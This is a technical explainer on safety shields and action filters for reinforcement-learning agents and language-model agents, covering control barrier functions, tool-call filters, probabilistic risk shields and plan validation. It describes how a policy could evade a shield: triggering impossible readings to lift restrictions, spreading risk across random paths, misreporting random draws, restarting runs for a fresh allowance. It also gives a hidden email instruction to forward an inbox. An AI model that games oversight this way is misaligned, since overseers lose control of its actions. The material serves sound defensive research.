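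An alarm of this kind misses faults that do not show in the readings. Suppose the gauge reads 3 litres low. The shield lets the valve open at a reading of 93, when the tank holds 96 litres, and three seconds later the tank may have to hold 102. Every reading along the way fits the model, so the alarm does not go off.

The policy can also cause a departure. If it can operate a second tap that the model leaves out, it can produce an impossible reading and then act without restriction. Training the policy to maximize reward favors this whenever the shield blocks actions that would score higher, provided the policy can discover that an impossible reading lifts the restriction.

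### The continuous version

A car's speed and position vary continuously, so they do not form a finite game. The usual filter for such systems is based on a *control barrier function*. Write the environment model as $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ is the control, such as an acceleration. The engineer looks for a function $h$ that is zero or positive on a set of safe states and negative outside it. The filter accepts a control only if

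$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, for example $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$. Far from the edge of the set, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the state stays in the set. Of the controls that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal $\pi(x)$:

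$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - \pi(x) \rVert^{2} \quad \text{subject to the inequality above}$$

For a given state, the inequality is linear in $u$, so a computer can solve this problem many times a second. A proposal that already meets the condition goes through unchanged.

Take a car that approaches a wall at speed $v$ from distance $d$ and can brake at no more than $b$. The distance itself is a poor choice for $h$, because a fast car near the wall still has a positive distance but can no longer stop. A better choice is the distance that would remain after full braking, $h = d - v^2/2b$. With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the inequality becomes

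$$u \le b\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At 20 metres a second, with $b = 8$ metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. When it is 45 metres from the wall, the filter lets it keep its speed but not accelerate. At 35 metres, the filter requires braking at half strength or more, and at 25 metres it requires full braking.

The set where $h$ is zero or positive serves as the winning region, since a safe continuation exists from every state in it. No general method finds a suitable $h$ for every machine. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that the guarantee also weakens when the assumptions about the environment fail during a run. On ice that cuts $b$ to 3, the car needs 67 metres to stop, but a filter that still uses $b = 8$ allows full speed at 45 metres.

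### Filters on tool calls

Bensalem and colleagues point out that language-model agents lack the environment model a shield needs. Filters for these agents therefore check each tool call against rules about the call, the history and any data they can look up. Most filters look ahead only a little or not at all.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a test and a response. One rule applies before a bank transfer, tests whether the recipient is a family member, and asks the user to confirm if not. Other responses stop the agent, run a fixed action or ask the language model to reconsider, though this last response is only as reliable as the model. In the main experiments, people wrote the rules, and ordinary code ran each test in 1 to 3 milliseconds.

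Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky tasks. The agent tried to run code in 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The paper's headline figure is over 90%, probably because it leaves out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested bug. Leaving those out gives 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 through as harmless. With a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

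In *VerAct*, Nguyen's filter separates a language model's proposals from a symbolic check of requirements such as medication limits and financial thresholds. Over 28,080 episodes with four language models, the agents succeeded in 80.1% and broke no constraint. Guardrails that generate code reached only 15.4%. When language models verified their own actions, performance fell by 41%, mainly because of confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). Ordinary code can handle time and arithmetic reliably, so it is better suited to these checks than a model.

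#### Checking that a compliant future exists

Agent-C, from Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, does look ahead in a limited way. Its rules concern the order of calls, such as "before reading an order, identify the customer who owns it". For a proposed call $c$ after history $\tau$, the filter passes a formula to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be made true:

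$$[\![\tau \cdot c]\!] \wedge [\![\Psi]\!]$$

Here $\Psi$ stands for the rules. The formula can be true only if some continuation of the trace obeys all of them. If the solver finds none, the filter discards the call and has the model generate another. The filter also discards the call if the solver runs out of time. Kamath and colleagues prove that after each call the filter returns, the trace can still be continued in a way that obeys all the rules.

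A shield is stricter than Agent-C because it requires a safe response to everything the environment might do, while Agent-C requires only one compliant future. In the tank example, a test like Agent-C's would let the valve open at 98 litres, because the level stays at 98 if inflow and outflow are both 1 litre a second. The difference hardly matters for a rule about identifying the customer first, which concerns the past. But it matters for "after opening a file, close it", because the solver can find a compliant future even when the tool that closes files is broken. If the agent then stops with the file open, Agent-C can only record that the run ended in an error.

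Kamath and colleagues tested the filter on simulated customer service. The middle column gives the share of runs that followed the rules without the filter. With the filter, the share was 100% in every row.

| Model and tasks | Compliant without filter | Task success within the rules, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5%, 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0%, 43.5% |
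| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0%, 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0%, 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5%, 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3%, 35.8% |

In 17 further retail tasks with a malicious user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of runs without the filter and in none with it.

The theorem explains the perfect compliance, but it covers only the formal rules, not the handbook they are based on. The handbook allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so it doesn't itself test whether the card exists or belongs to the customer. For actions that need the customer's consent, the researchers added a tool that records the approval. The agent calls this tool itself, so it could record consent that the customer never gave. Fixed code that asks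 the customer for consent, as in the study by Hong and colleagues, would prevent this.

#### When a language model writes the rules

Writing rules takes expertise, so several teams have had a language model write them. The results depend on how precise the instructions are. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail handbook, and the resulting rules performed as well as handwritten ones in a test with one small model. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 looser guidelines for the household robot, and its rules caught only 71% of the hazards. One rule banned all pouring, including watering a plant. For the coding agent, some rules protected only the files named in the examples.

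Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a proof. From a request in plain language, a model writes a Python function that accepts or rejects actions, together with formal conditions on it. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\ p\ \{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

which means that if the conditions $C_{\text{pre}}$ hold before function $p$ runs, the conditions $C_{\text{post}}$ hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again. The finished function checks each action during the run. Bensalem and colleagues describe the rate of successful attacks against VeriGuard as near zero.

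The proof shows that the function meets the conditions, but a language model wrote the conditions too. Another model fills in the function's arguments during the run. In one of VeriGuard's benchmarks, hospital staff may see only the data that their role permits. If the model enters the wrong role, the function correctly applies the permissions for that role instead of the person's actual role, and the proof is still valid.

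*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also lets a language model write the rules, but limits what later changes can do. Each rule allows or forbids a tool with certain arguments, and the filter blocks any call that no rule allows. The model derives the first rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent finds out more. An SMT solver determines whether a change would allow any new call. If it wouldn't, the change takes effect at once; otherwise it needs approval.

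In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first rules allow only a search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting messages, which requires approval. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. Even if this instruction leads the model to propose a rule that allows the forwarding, the solver detects that the rule expands the agent's permissions, and the approver can refuse it.

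Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks hidden in an agent's data, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval. The guarantee depends on who gives that approval, since an operator can set Progent to approve every update.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's updates may loosen the rules when a tool's output contains an attack. The solver prevents this as long as the approver refuses the change. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that Progent checks only tool calls, so attacks on the agent's text replies get through. Even a permitted call can carry such an attack, because the Slack rule in the example fixes the recipient but allows any message.

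#### When a language model runs the check

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes ACCORD, in which a second language model receives the task, the history and the code the agent is about to run. This model can look up information but not change it, and it approves or rejects the code. ACCORD needs no written rules and can catch an action that is allowed but mistaken, such as a refund for the wrong order. As with other model judges, though, text written by the agent can mislead it.

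Symbolic filters can approve a valid action that makes the wrong change. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) checks only whether an action, as written, is valid and unambiguous, not whether the intended change is correct. A refund for the wrong order, for example, can satisfy every rule about amounts, owners and payment methods. A designer could add a second model to check each call and let the call through only if both the filter and the model accept it. The model could then block more calls, but it could not weaken the symbolic guarantee.

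### What it costs to check every action

Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second, and those for a small grid world and a simulated car in two seconds. The computation grows quickly for larger problems because the game needs a state for every combination of circumstances that the rule depends on. If one rule depended on the combined states of three tanks with 600 states each, the game would have 216 million states. Engineers can merge similar states, but the shield then has to treat each group like its most dangerous member, so it blocks more safe actions.

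In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues avoid the full computation by analysing, during the run, only what could happen in the next $k$ steps. Their shield tolerates small risks, but a short look-ahead can miss danger even in a model without probabilities. With $k = 2$, opening the tank's valve at 95 litres looks safe, because the level is at most 99 after two seconds. But the valve must then stay open for a third second, and the level may reach 101. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a $k$ larger than the number of steps between one decision and the next.

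Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, use no environment model. The designer specifies which actions are unsafe in which states, and the shield checks each proposed action against that specification. This saves computation, but the designer would have to work out the tank's limits of 93 and 4 litres by hand. If the designer overlooks the three-second hold, the shield enforces the wrong limits.

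Every filter also depends on what it can observe. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, the policy played a submarine video game from the screen, while the shield read depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, which would not be possible on a real submarine. If the tank's gauge can be wrong by 2 litres either way, a shield that uses only the current reading must bar opening the valve when the gauge reads above 91 litres and closing it when the gauge reads below 6. For tool calls, the facts a filter needs may not be available yet. Bensalem and colleagues describe a care robot whose instructions include a visit to Room 15. Checking the instructions can establish that the visit avoids rest hours, but only information gathered on the day shows that the room is closed for a clinical procedure.

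Checking takes time as well. Könighofer and colleagues cannot give an upper limit on their computation time, so their method suits agents that can wait, such as a robot that must choose a direction only when it reaches the end of a corridor. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C raised the average time for a customer-service task from 333 to 480 seconds. A software agent can often wait that long, but the data may change in the meantime, and Agent-C assumes that no other process alters them. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 10 metres during a half-second check, so its filter has to start braking 10 metres earlier.

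## Checking actions when some risk is allowed

The water tank's shield can enforce its rule without exception because the tank always has a safe action. In other settings, every useful action carries some chance of harm. A shield that barred every action with any risk of collision would keep a taxi in the depot. Heck and colleagues tested a milder case in a simulated corridor with slippery cells and a pit. An agent trained only for reward fell into the pit with probability 0.125. A shield that permitted only the lowest-risk actions in each state removed this risk but allowed 2% of the agent's choices.

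A designer who can accept some risk can instead set a limit $\nu$ on its probability:

$$\Pr(\text{the run ever reaches a harmful state}) \le \nu$$

The limit applies to the run as a whole, while a shield has to decide about one action at a time.

### Judging each action on its own

The *delta-shield* of Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compares each action with the safest one available. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from state $s$. Let $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ be the probability of harm if the agent takes action $a$ now and then acts as safely as possible. The shield permits $a$ if

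$$\delta \cdot Q_{\min}(s,a) \le V_{\min}(s)$$

The shield allows only the lowest-risk actions when $\delta = 1$ and allows all actions when $\delta = 0$. In an example from *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), $\delta = 1/2$ and the safest policy causes harm with probability 10%, so the shield accepts any action that keeps the probability of harm at or below 20%.

If a riskless action exists, $V_{\min}$ is zero and the ratio test rejects every risky action, but if the safest action has a 40% risk, the shield allows an action with an 80% risk. Heck and colleagues also tested an additive version, which allows a fixed increase over the lowest risk.

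Delta-shields can help a lot in practice. Jansen and colleagues trained an agent on 300 games of Pac-Man with a shield that looked ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of training games won from 4% to 84%. In a large maze with four ghosts, the agent still won no games, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded.

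However, the test starts afresh at every step, so small risks can add up. Heck and colleagues show this with a chain of three steps. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that causes harm with probability 0.1. The third step carries a risk of 0.1 whatever the agent does. The lowest achievable risk is therefore 0.1 at every point in the chain. Taking the risky action at the first step raises it to

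$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$$

which is less than double, so a shield with $\delta = 1/2$ permits the action. At the second step the numbers are the same, and the shield permits the risky action again. The total risk is

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$$

If the chain had twenty optional risks instead of two, the shield would permit them all, and the total risk would be $1 - 0.9^{21}$, or about 0.89.

A fixed ceiling has the same fault. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the shield blocks any action with $Q_{\min}$ above 0.2. Both risky actions score 0.19, so the shield allows both, and the total risk again exceeds the limit. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still cause a violation with high probability. They considered judging each action by the worst that could follow it, but this can leave the agent with no permitted action.

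Researchers still use local tests, which need only the current state. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) uses the delta-shield's test in a short look-ahead. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ignores past risk and permits any action that can meet the threshold. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks whether the next few steps can be safe enough. If no action passes, it permits the actions closest in safety to the safest one.

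### Why no shield can have both properties

A designer would want a shield to have *strong safety*, meaning that every policy stays within the risk limit when run behind the shield. Heck and colleagues also consider *strong permissiveness*, meaning that the shield leaves unchanged every policy that already stays within the limit. A shield for an absolute rule, where the limit is zero, can have both properties. But Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can have both.

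Their example has five states and a limit of 0.5. From the start, a fair coin flip sends the agent to a left room or a right room. In each room, one action ends the run harmlessly and the other ends it in harm. Three policies matter for the proof:

| Policy | Left room | Right room | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful action | Harmless action | 0.5 |
| B | Harmless action | Harmful action | 0.5 |
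| C | Harmful action | Harmful action | 1 |

Policies A and B are within the limit, but policy C is not. Suppose an engineer put C behind a shield that had both properties. The shield would have to change C's choice in at least one room, because otherwise harm would be certain.

If the shield changes C's choice in the left room, it also changes policy A's, because A reaches that room by the same path and proposes the same action, so the shield receives identical inputs. But A is within the limit, so the shield is not strongly permissive. If the shield leaves C's choice in the left room unchanged, it must change C's choice in the right room. By the same reasoning, it then also changes B's choice there, although B is within the limit. Either way, the shield lacks one of the two properties.

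Adding a random event at the start extends the argument to other risk limits. For a limit of 0.1, the agent reaches the coin flip in only 20% of runs and finishes harmlessly in the rest. The total risk is then at most 0.1 exactly when the risk in runs that reach the coin flip is at most 0.5. For a limit above 0.5, some runs must end in harm immediately.

Whether the harmful action is acceptable in the left room depends on what the policy would have done in the right room, which the shield cannot observe in a run that goes left. A faster computer or a better algorithm would not help, because the limit applies to all the paths a run might take and the shield observes only one. With a limit of zero the problem disappears, since the harmful action is then unacceptable in the left room whatever the policy would do in the right room.

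### Assuming the best or the worst about other paths

A shield therefore needs an assumption about the paths it can't observe. Heck and colleagues define an *optimistic* shield, which assumes the agent acts as safely as possible on all of them, and a *pessimistic* shield, which assumes it acts as dangerously as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total called *incurred risk*. Let $h_k$ be the run up to step $k$, and let $d_{k+1}$ be the policy's choice at that step, which may be a random mixture of actions. Then

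$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_{k+1}) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big)$$

Each term is the amount by which a choice raised the lowest achievable risk, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point on the path. The budget is $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$, the gap between the limit and the lowest risk achievable from the start. If a choice would make the total exceed the budget, the shield allows only the lowest-risk actions.

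*Incurred safety* uses the highest possible risks, $V_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$, in the same way:

$$\text{incurred safety} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k, d_{k+1})\big)$$

The pessimistic shield permits a risky choice only once this total reaches $V_{\max}(s_0) - \nu$. By then, the agent has avoided enough risk that the limit holds even if it takes the riskiest actions on every other path.

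Heck and colleagues work through the three-step chain with a limit of 0.2. The risk from the start is at least 0.1 and at most 0.271. Suppose the policy picks the risky or the harmless action at the first step with equal probability. The lowest achievable risk is 0.19 after the risky action and 0.1 after the harmless one, so the incurred risk is

$$0.5 \times 0.19 + 0.5 \times 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.045$$

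The budget is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$, so the optimistic shield permits the choice. The highest possible risk is 0.271 after the risky action and 0.19 after the harmless one, which gives an incurred safety of

$$0.271 - (0.5 \times 0.271 + 0.5 \times 0.19) = 0.0405$$

The pessimistic shield requires $0.271 - 0.2 = 0.071$ and therefore blocks the choice.

The optimistic shield keeps a total of the incurred risk, so it stops the accumulation that the delta-shield misses. If the policy takes the risky action at the first step with probability 1, the incurred risk is 0.09 and the shield permits it. A second risky action would add $0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.081$, for a total of 0.171, so the shield blocks it. The run's risk is then 0.19, which is within the limit.

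The total doesn't help in the two-room example. In the left room, the harmful action has an incurred risk of $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, exactly the budget, so the optimistic shield permits it. The shield also permits the harmful action in the right room, so it leaves policy C unchanged, and harm is certain. The pessimistic shield blocks the harmful action in both rooms, which reduces the risk to zero even though 0.5 was acceptable.

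These results match what Heck and colleagues prove in general. The optimistic shield is strongly permissive, but it guarantees only that the choices along any single path fit some safe policy. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe, but it may block a safe policy whenever an unsafe one could have made the same choices so far.

### Building a shield from logs

Between these two are shields that are strongly safe and as permissive as safety allows. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield *saturated* if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the two-room example, one saturated shield permits the harmful action only on the left, and another permits it only on the right. A third lets the policy take the harmful action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right, since

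$$0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.5$$

The limit alone doesn't determine which of these shields to use. The designer has to decide which risks are worth taking.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the proof gives no general method for finding one. They approach it step by step from a log of what an agent did or tried to do:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the lowest-risk actions.
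2. Take the next entry in the log, which consists of a history and the choice the policy made there.
3. Add that choice to the permitted ones, together with the earlier choices that led to it.
4. Compute the highest risk that any policy could reach behind the enlarged shield.
5. Keep the addition if this risk is within the limit, and discard it otherwise.

If the log for the two rooms starts with the harmful action on the left, the highest risk becomes 0.5, so the shield keeps the entry. If the next entry is the harmful action on the right, keeping it would raise the risk to 1, so the shield discards it. The order of the log matters because risky choices of little value can use up the limit before the shield reaches useful ones. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the log first.

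The shield can also start without a log and learn from each episode (one complete run from the starting state). It blocks a new risky choice the first time and may permit it from the next episode onwards.

In the two-room example, updating the shield at once breaks the guarantee, even though it can avoid blocking choices that turn out to be acceptable. Whichever room the coin sends policy C to, the updated shield permits the harmful action there, because it has not yet permitted the one in the other room. Each updated shield is safe by itself, but the coin determines which one the agent gets, and C causes harm every time. If updates happen only after the episode ends, the permitted choices are fixed before the coin flip.

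### What the shields permitted in tests

Heck and colleagues compared the shields in four simulated environments: the corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery maps. In each environment they tested an agent trained only for reward, a more cautious agent and one that acted at random, each with three limits. They built the log-based shields from a million steps of the agent's behaviour. The table gives the results on the drone maps for the reward-only agent with a limit of 0.2. The smaller map has 1,859 states and the larger about 87,000.

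| Shield | Small map: risk | Small map: choices permitted | Large map: risk | Large map: choices permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% | 0.912 | 100% |
| Lowest-risk actions only | 0.000 | 21% | 0.000 | 16% |
| Additive delta-shield | 0.240 | 100% | 0.139 | 92% |
| Optimistic | 0.242 | 100% | 0.586 | 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0.000 | 21% | 0.000 | 16% |
| Built from logs | 0.200 | 66% | 0.200 | 74% |
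| Updated after each episode | 0.160 | 54% | 0.197 | 73% |
| Built from logs, current state only | 0.054 | 24% | 0.000 | 16% |

The pessimistic shield is no more useful here than one that permits only the lowest-risk actions. The log-based shield uses almost exactly the risk allowed and permits three to five times as many choices. Updating after each episode works nearly as well and needs no data in advance.

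On the large map, the delta-shield stayed within the risk limit and permitted more than any of the safe shields, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the limit. In the power-management problem, it left the reward-only agent's risk at 0.479 with a limit of 0.01. The optimistic shield also exceeded that limit, allowing a risk of 0.161 on the small drone map.

The last row of the table shows what is lost by ignoring the history, but for the random agent, ignoring it helped. On the small map with a limit of 0.2, the shield that used only the current state permitted 81% of choices, while the one that used the full history permitted 72%. A random agent seldom repeats a history exactly, so a log of its past runs probably matches few of its later ones.

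Shielding took a moderate amount of computation. The shield that updates after each episode handled 700 to 1,800 choices a second, including the simulation. It slows down as episodes get longer. On the small drone map, the rate fell from 2,200 choices a second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes. A larger obstacle is that all these shields require the environment model's exact probabilities, so they can't be used with most language-model agents.

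### Having the policy declare its risks

The impossibility proof covers shields that receive only the policy's choice of action. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require more from the policy. The agent carries a risk allowance $q$, which starts at the limit. With each action $a$, the policy must also declare an allowance $q'(s')$ for every state $s'$ that could come next. The shield accepts the declaration if

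$$\sum_{s'} \mathcal{P}(s,a,s')\, q'(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q'(s') \ge V_{\min}(s')$$

The average of the declared allowances may not exceed the current allowance, and each state must get at least the lowest risk achievable from it. In the two-room example, policy A declares 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, which averages 0.5. Policy B declares the reverse. Policy C would need 1 for both, so the shield rejects it. Because the policy declares its allowances before the coin lands, the shield can take into account what the policy may do in the other room.

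Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy trained under these conditions stays within the limit, and that with exact values of $V_{\min}$ the best of them is as good as the best safe policy without a shield. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because the shield allows a safe policy only if it comes with a suitable declaration. An engineer therefore can't put the shield in front of a finished policy that outputs only actions. In tests, the shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training, including in a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. They usually learned somewhat more slowly than unshielded agents, and much more slowly when they had to find a safe way across a bridge over lava.

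Estimating unknown probabilities from data introduces errors. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a range and designs the shield for the worst values in it. With 95% confidence, the ranges contain all the true probabilities. The robust shields kept to the limit, while shields based on single estimates often broke it unless they had many samples. In one version of Pac-Man, however, the ranges were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit. *ProSh* (2025) uses allowances without a known model, but its guarantees are only approximate.

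*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides the limit among the steps instead of using declarations. Step $t$ gets a share $\epsilon_t$, and the shares add up to no more than $\nu$. The shield permits an action if the risk of taking it and then handing over to a backup controller is below $\epsilon_t$. Otherwise the backup acts. With exact probabilities, this method earned higher rewards than declared allowances in all four environments where the paper compares the two.

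Dividing the risk limit equally among steps can leave most of it unused. With a limit of 0.1 and 50 steps, each step gets 0.002, so an action with a risk of 0.01 is never allowed, even if the agent needs it only once. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also describe a rule that carries unused risk forward.

Their safety theorem for fixed shares also leaves out some of the backup's own risk. It requires this risk to be below $\nu$ at the start, but it doesn't add it to the shares. Take a limit of 0.1 divided equally between two steps. If the first step carries an unavoidable risk of 0.09, the shield hands it to the backup. If the policy then proposes an action with a risk of 0.04, the shield permits it because 0.04 is below 0.05. The total is

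$$1 - 0.91 \times 0.96 \approx 0.126$$

The sum is a valid limit if the backup has no risk of its own at the start. Otherwise, an assessor should add the backup's starting risk to the shares.

### When a policy spreads its risk

A policy trained for reward will take many small risks if each one raises expected reward and the shield permits it. Delta-shields and fixed ceilings do not protect against this, as the chain with twenty optional risks shows.

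The optimistic shield stops such a policy in a simple chain, but not when random events can send a run down many paths. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and a riskless option is always available. After five fair coin flips, each path has a probability of 1/32, about 0.031. An action that is certain to cause harm then adds only 0.031 to the incurred risk, so the shield permits it. A policy that takes such an action on every path causes harm in every run. The policy can create this randomness itself by choosing at random between equivalent actions, because its own random choices also count towards $\Pr(h_k)$.

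The pessimistic shield keeps total risk within the limit, however the policy spreads that risk. So do saturated shields, log-based shields that stay fixed during an episode, and shields with declared allowances. The proofs for these shields bound the total risk over all paths. Dividing the limit among the steps also keeps total risk within it, as long as the backup's starting risk is counted.

If a shield permits a risky action with probability 0.3, these guarantees require a program outside the policy to make the random draw. Otherwise, the policy could report 0.3 and take the action every time.

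The limit also applies to a single run. An agent with a risk of 0.05 per run causes harm at least once in 50 independent runs with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

A policy that can end one run and start another could therefore get a new risk allowance each time. To keep the risk over all 50 runs below 0.05, the designer would have to limit each run's risk to about 0.001.

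## Checking a plan before any of it runs

An action filter can let an agent start a job that it cannot finish within the rules. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a company's security team that must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If its plan contains no request for approval, a filter stops it only when it tries to disconnect the computer, after it has investigated a security alert. A *plan validator* receives the whole plan and can reject it before any tool runs. It can also check that the plan includes required later steps, such as a confirmation after a payment, which Ray's gate could not enforce.

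### A short plan, checked step by step

Researchers often write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains the language using the example of a delivery truck. A domain file lists the predicates and possible actions, and a task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it is taken, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.

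Suppose a truck, a red package and a blue package are all in Paris, and the goal is to have both packages in London.

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load a package in a city | Truck and package are in that city | Package is in the truck | Package is in the city |
| Drive from one city to another | Truck is in the first city, and a road connects the two | Truck is in the second city | Truck is in the first city |
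| Unload a package in a city | Truck is in that city, and the package is in the truck | Package is in the city | Package is in the truck |

A state $s$ is the set of facts that are currently true. For each action $a$ in the plan, the validator tests the preconditions and then computes the next state:

$$\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s, \qquad s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

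After the last action, it tests whether the final state contains the goal. Suppose a language model proposes to deliver the red package first and then the blue one:

| Step | Preconditions | Truck | Red package | Blue package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load red in Paris | Hold | Paris | In truck | Paris |
| 2. Drive to London | Hold | London | In truck | Paris |
| 3. Unload red in London | Hold | London | London | Paris |
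| 4. Load blue in Paris | Fail, because the truck is in London | | | |

The validator rejects the plan and reports the unmet precondition at step 4. The model can fix the plan by loading both packages before the drive. If the plan had stopped after step 3, every action would have worked, but the plan would have failed the goal test.

By this point the validator has computed the whole trace that the plan produces in the model, so it can also check rules about the trace. If the truck may carry only one package at a time, a plan that loads both at once breaks the rule, and the shortest valid plan has seven steps, including a drive back to Paris.

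Checking a plan takes one pass through its steps, even when finding it took a long search. The result does not depend on who or what wrote the plan. But the plan is checked against a model of the world, which may be wrong, so a valid plan still fails if it uses a road that is open in the model but closed on the day.

### A language model proposes and critics decide

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, built a general design around such checks:

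1. A language model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. A set of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness. One of them can be VAL, a standard validator for PDDL plans. Soft critics judge matters such as style and may themselves be language models.
3. If every hard critic accepts the plan, it goes to the user or to the program that will carry it out.
4. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The feedback can be a bare rejection, one error or a list of all errors.

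The loop is sound because its hard critics are. It never returns a plan that VAL rejects, however bad the model's proposals are. The model's skill determines only whether the loop finds a plan. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the loop solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, and 70% in a logistics domain. It solved only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with disguised names, but every plan it returned was still correct according to VAL's model of the domain.

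Someone has to write that model, and Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model can draft it for experts to correct. The experts' corrections matter a great deal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated planning problems into PDDL. The syntax was valid in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of the translations represented the problem correctly. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2% correct. Those language models are old by now, but a validator gives no warning when the model it checks plans against is wrong.

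The title's claim that language models can't plan is out of date. It rested on results such as those for GPT-4, which produced correct plans only about 12% of the time. Corrêa and colleagues gave newer models 360 fresh tasks from eight planning domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps.

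The PlanBench benchmark, on which Kambhampati and colleagues had reported very low scores, is also nearly solved. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench task sets, with or without the paper's PDDL-based method.

A valid plan can still be a poor one. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) warns that the share of problems solved often doesn't show how good the plans are. In Blocksworld, for instance, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then rebuilt the towers. VAL accepts these extra moves unless the task limits them.

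### A weak proposer and an untrusted one

In LLM-Modulo, the validator makes up for a weak planner, so it becomes less useful as planners improve. Corrêa and colleagues still ran every plan through VAL, because a language model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid. But if a model gets nearly all its plans right and mistakes do little harm, a designer could reasonably leave the validator out.

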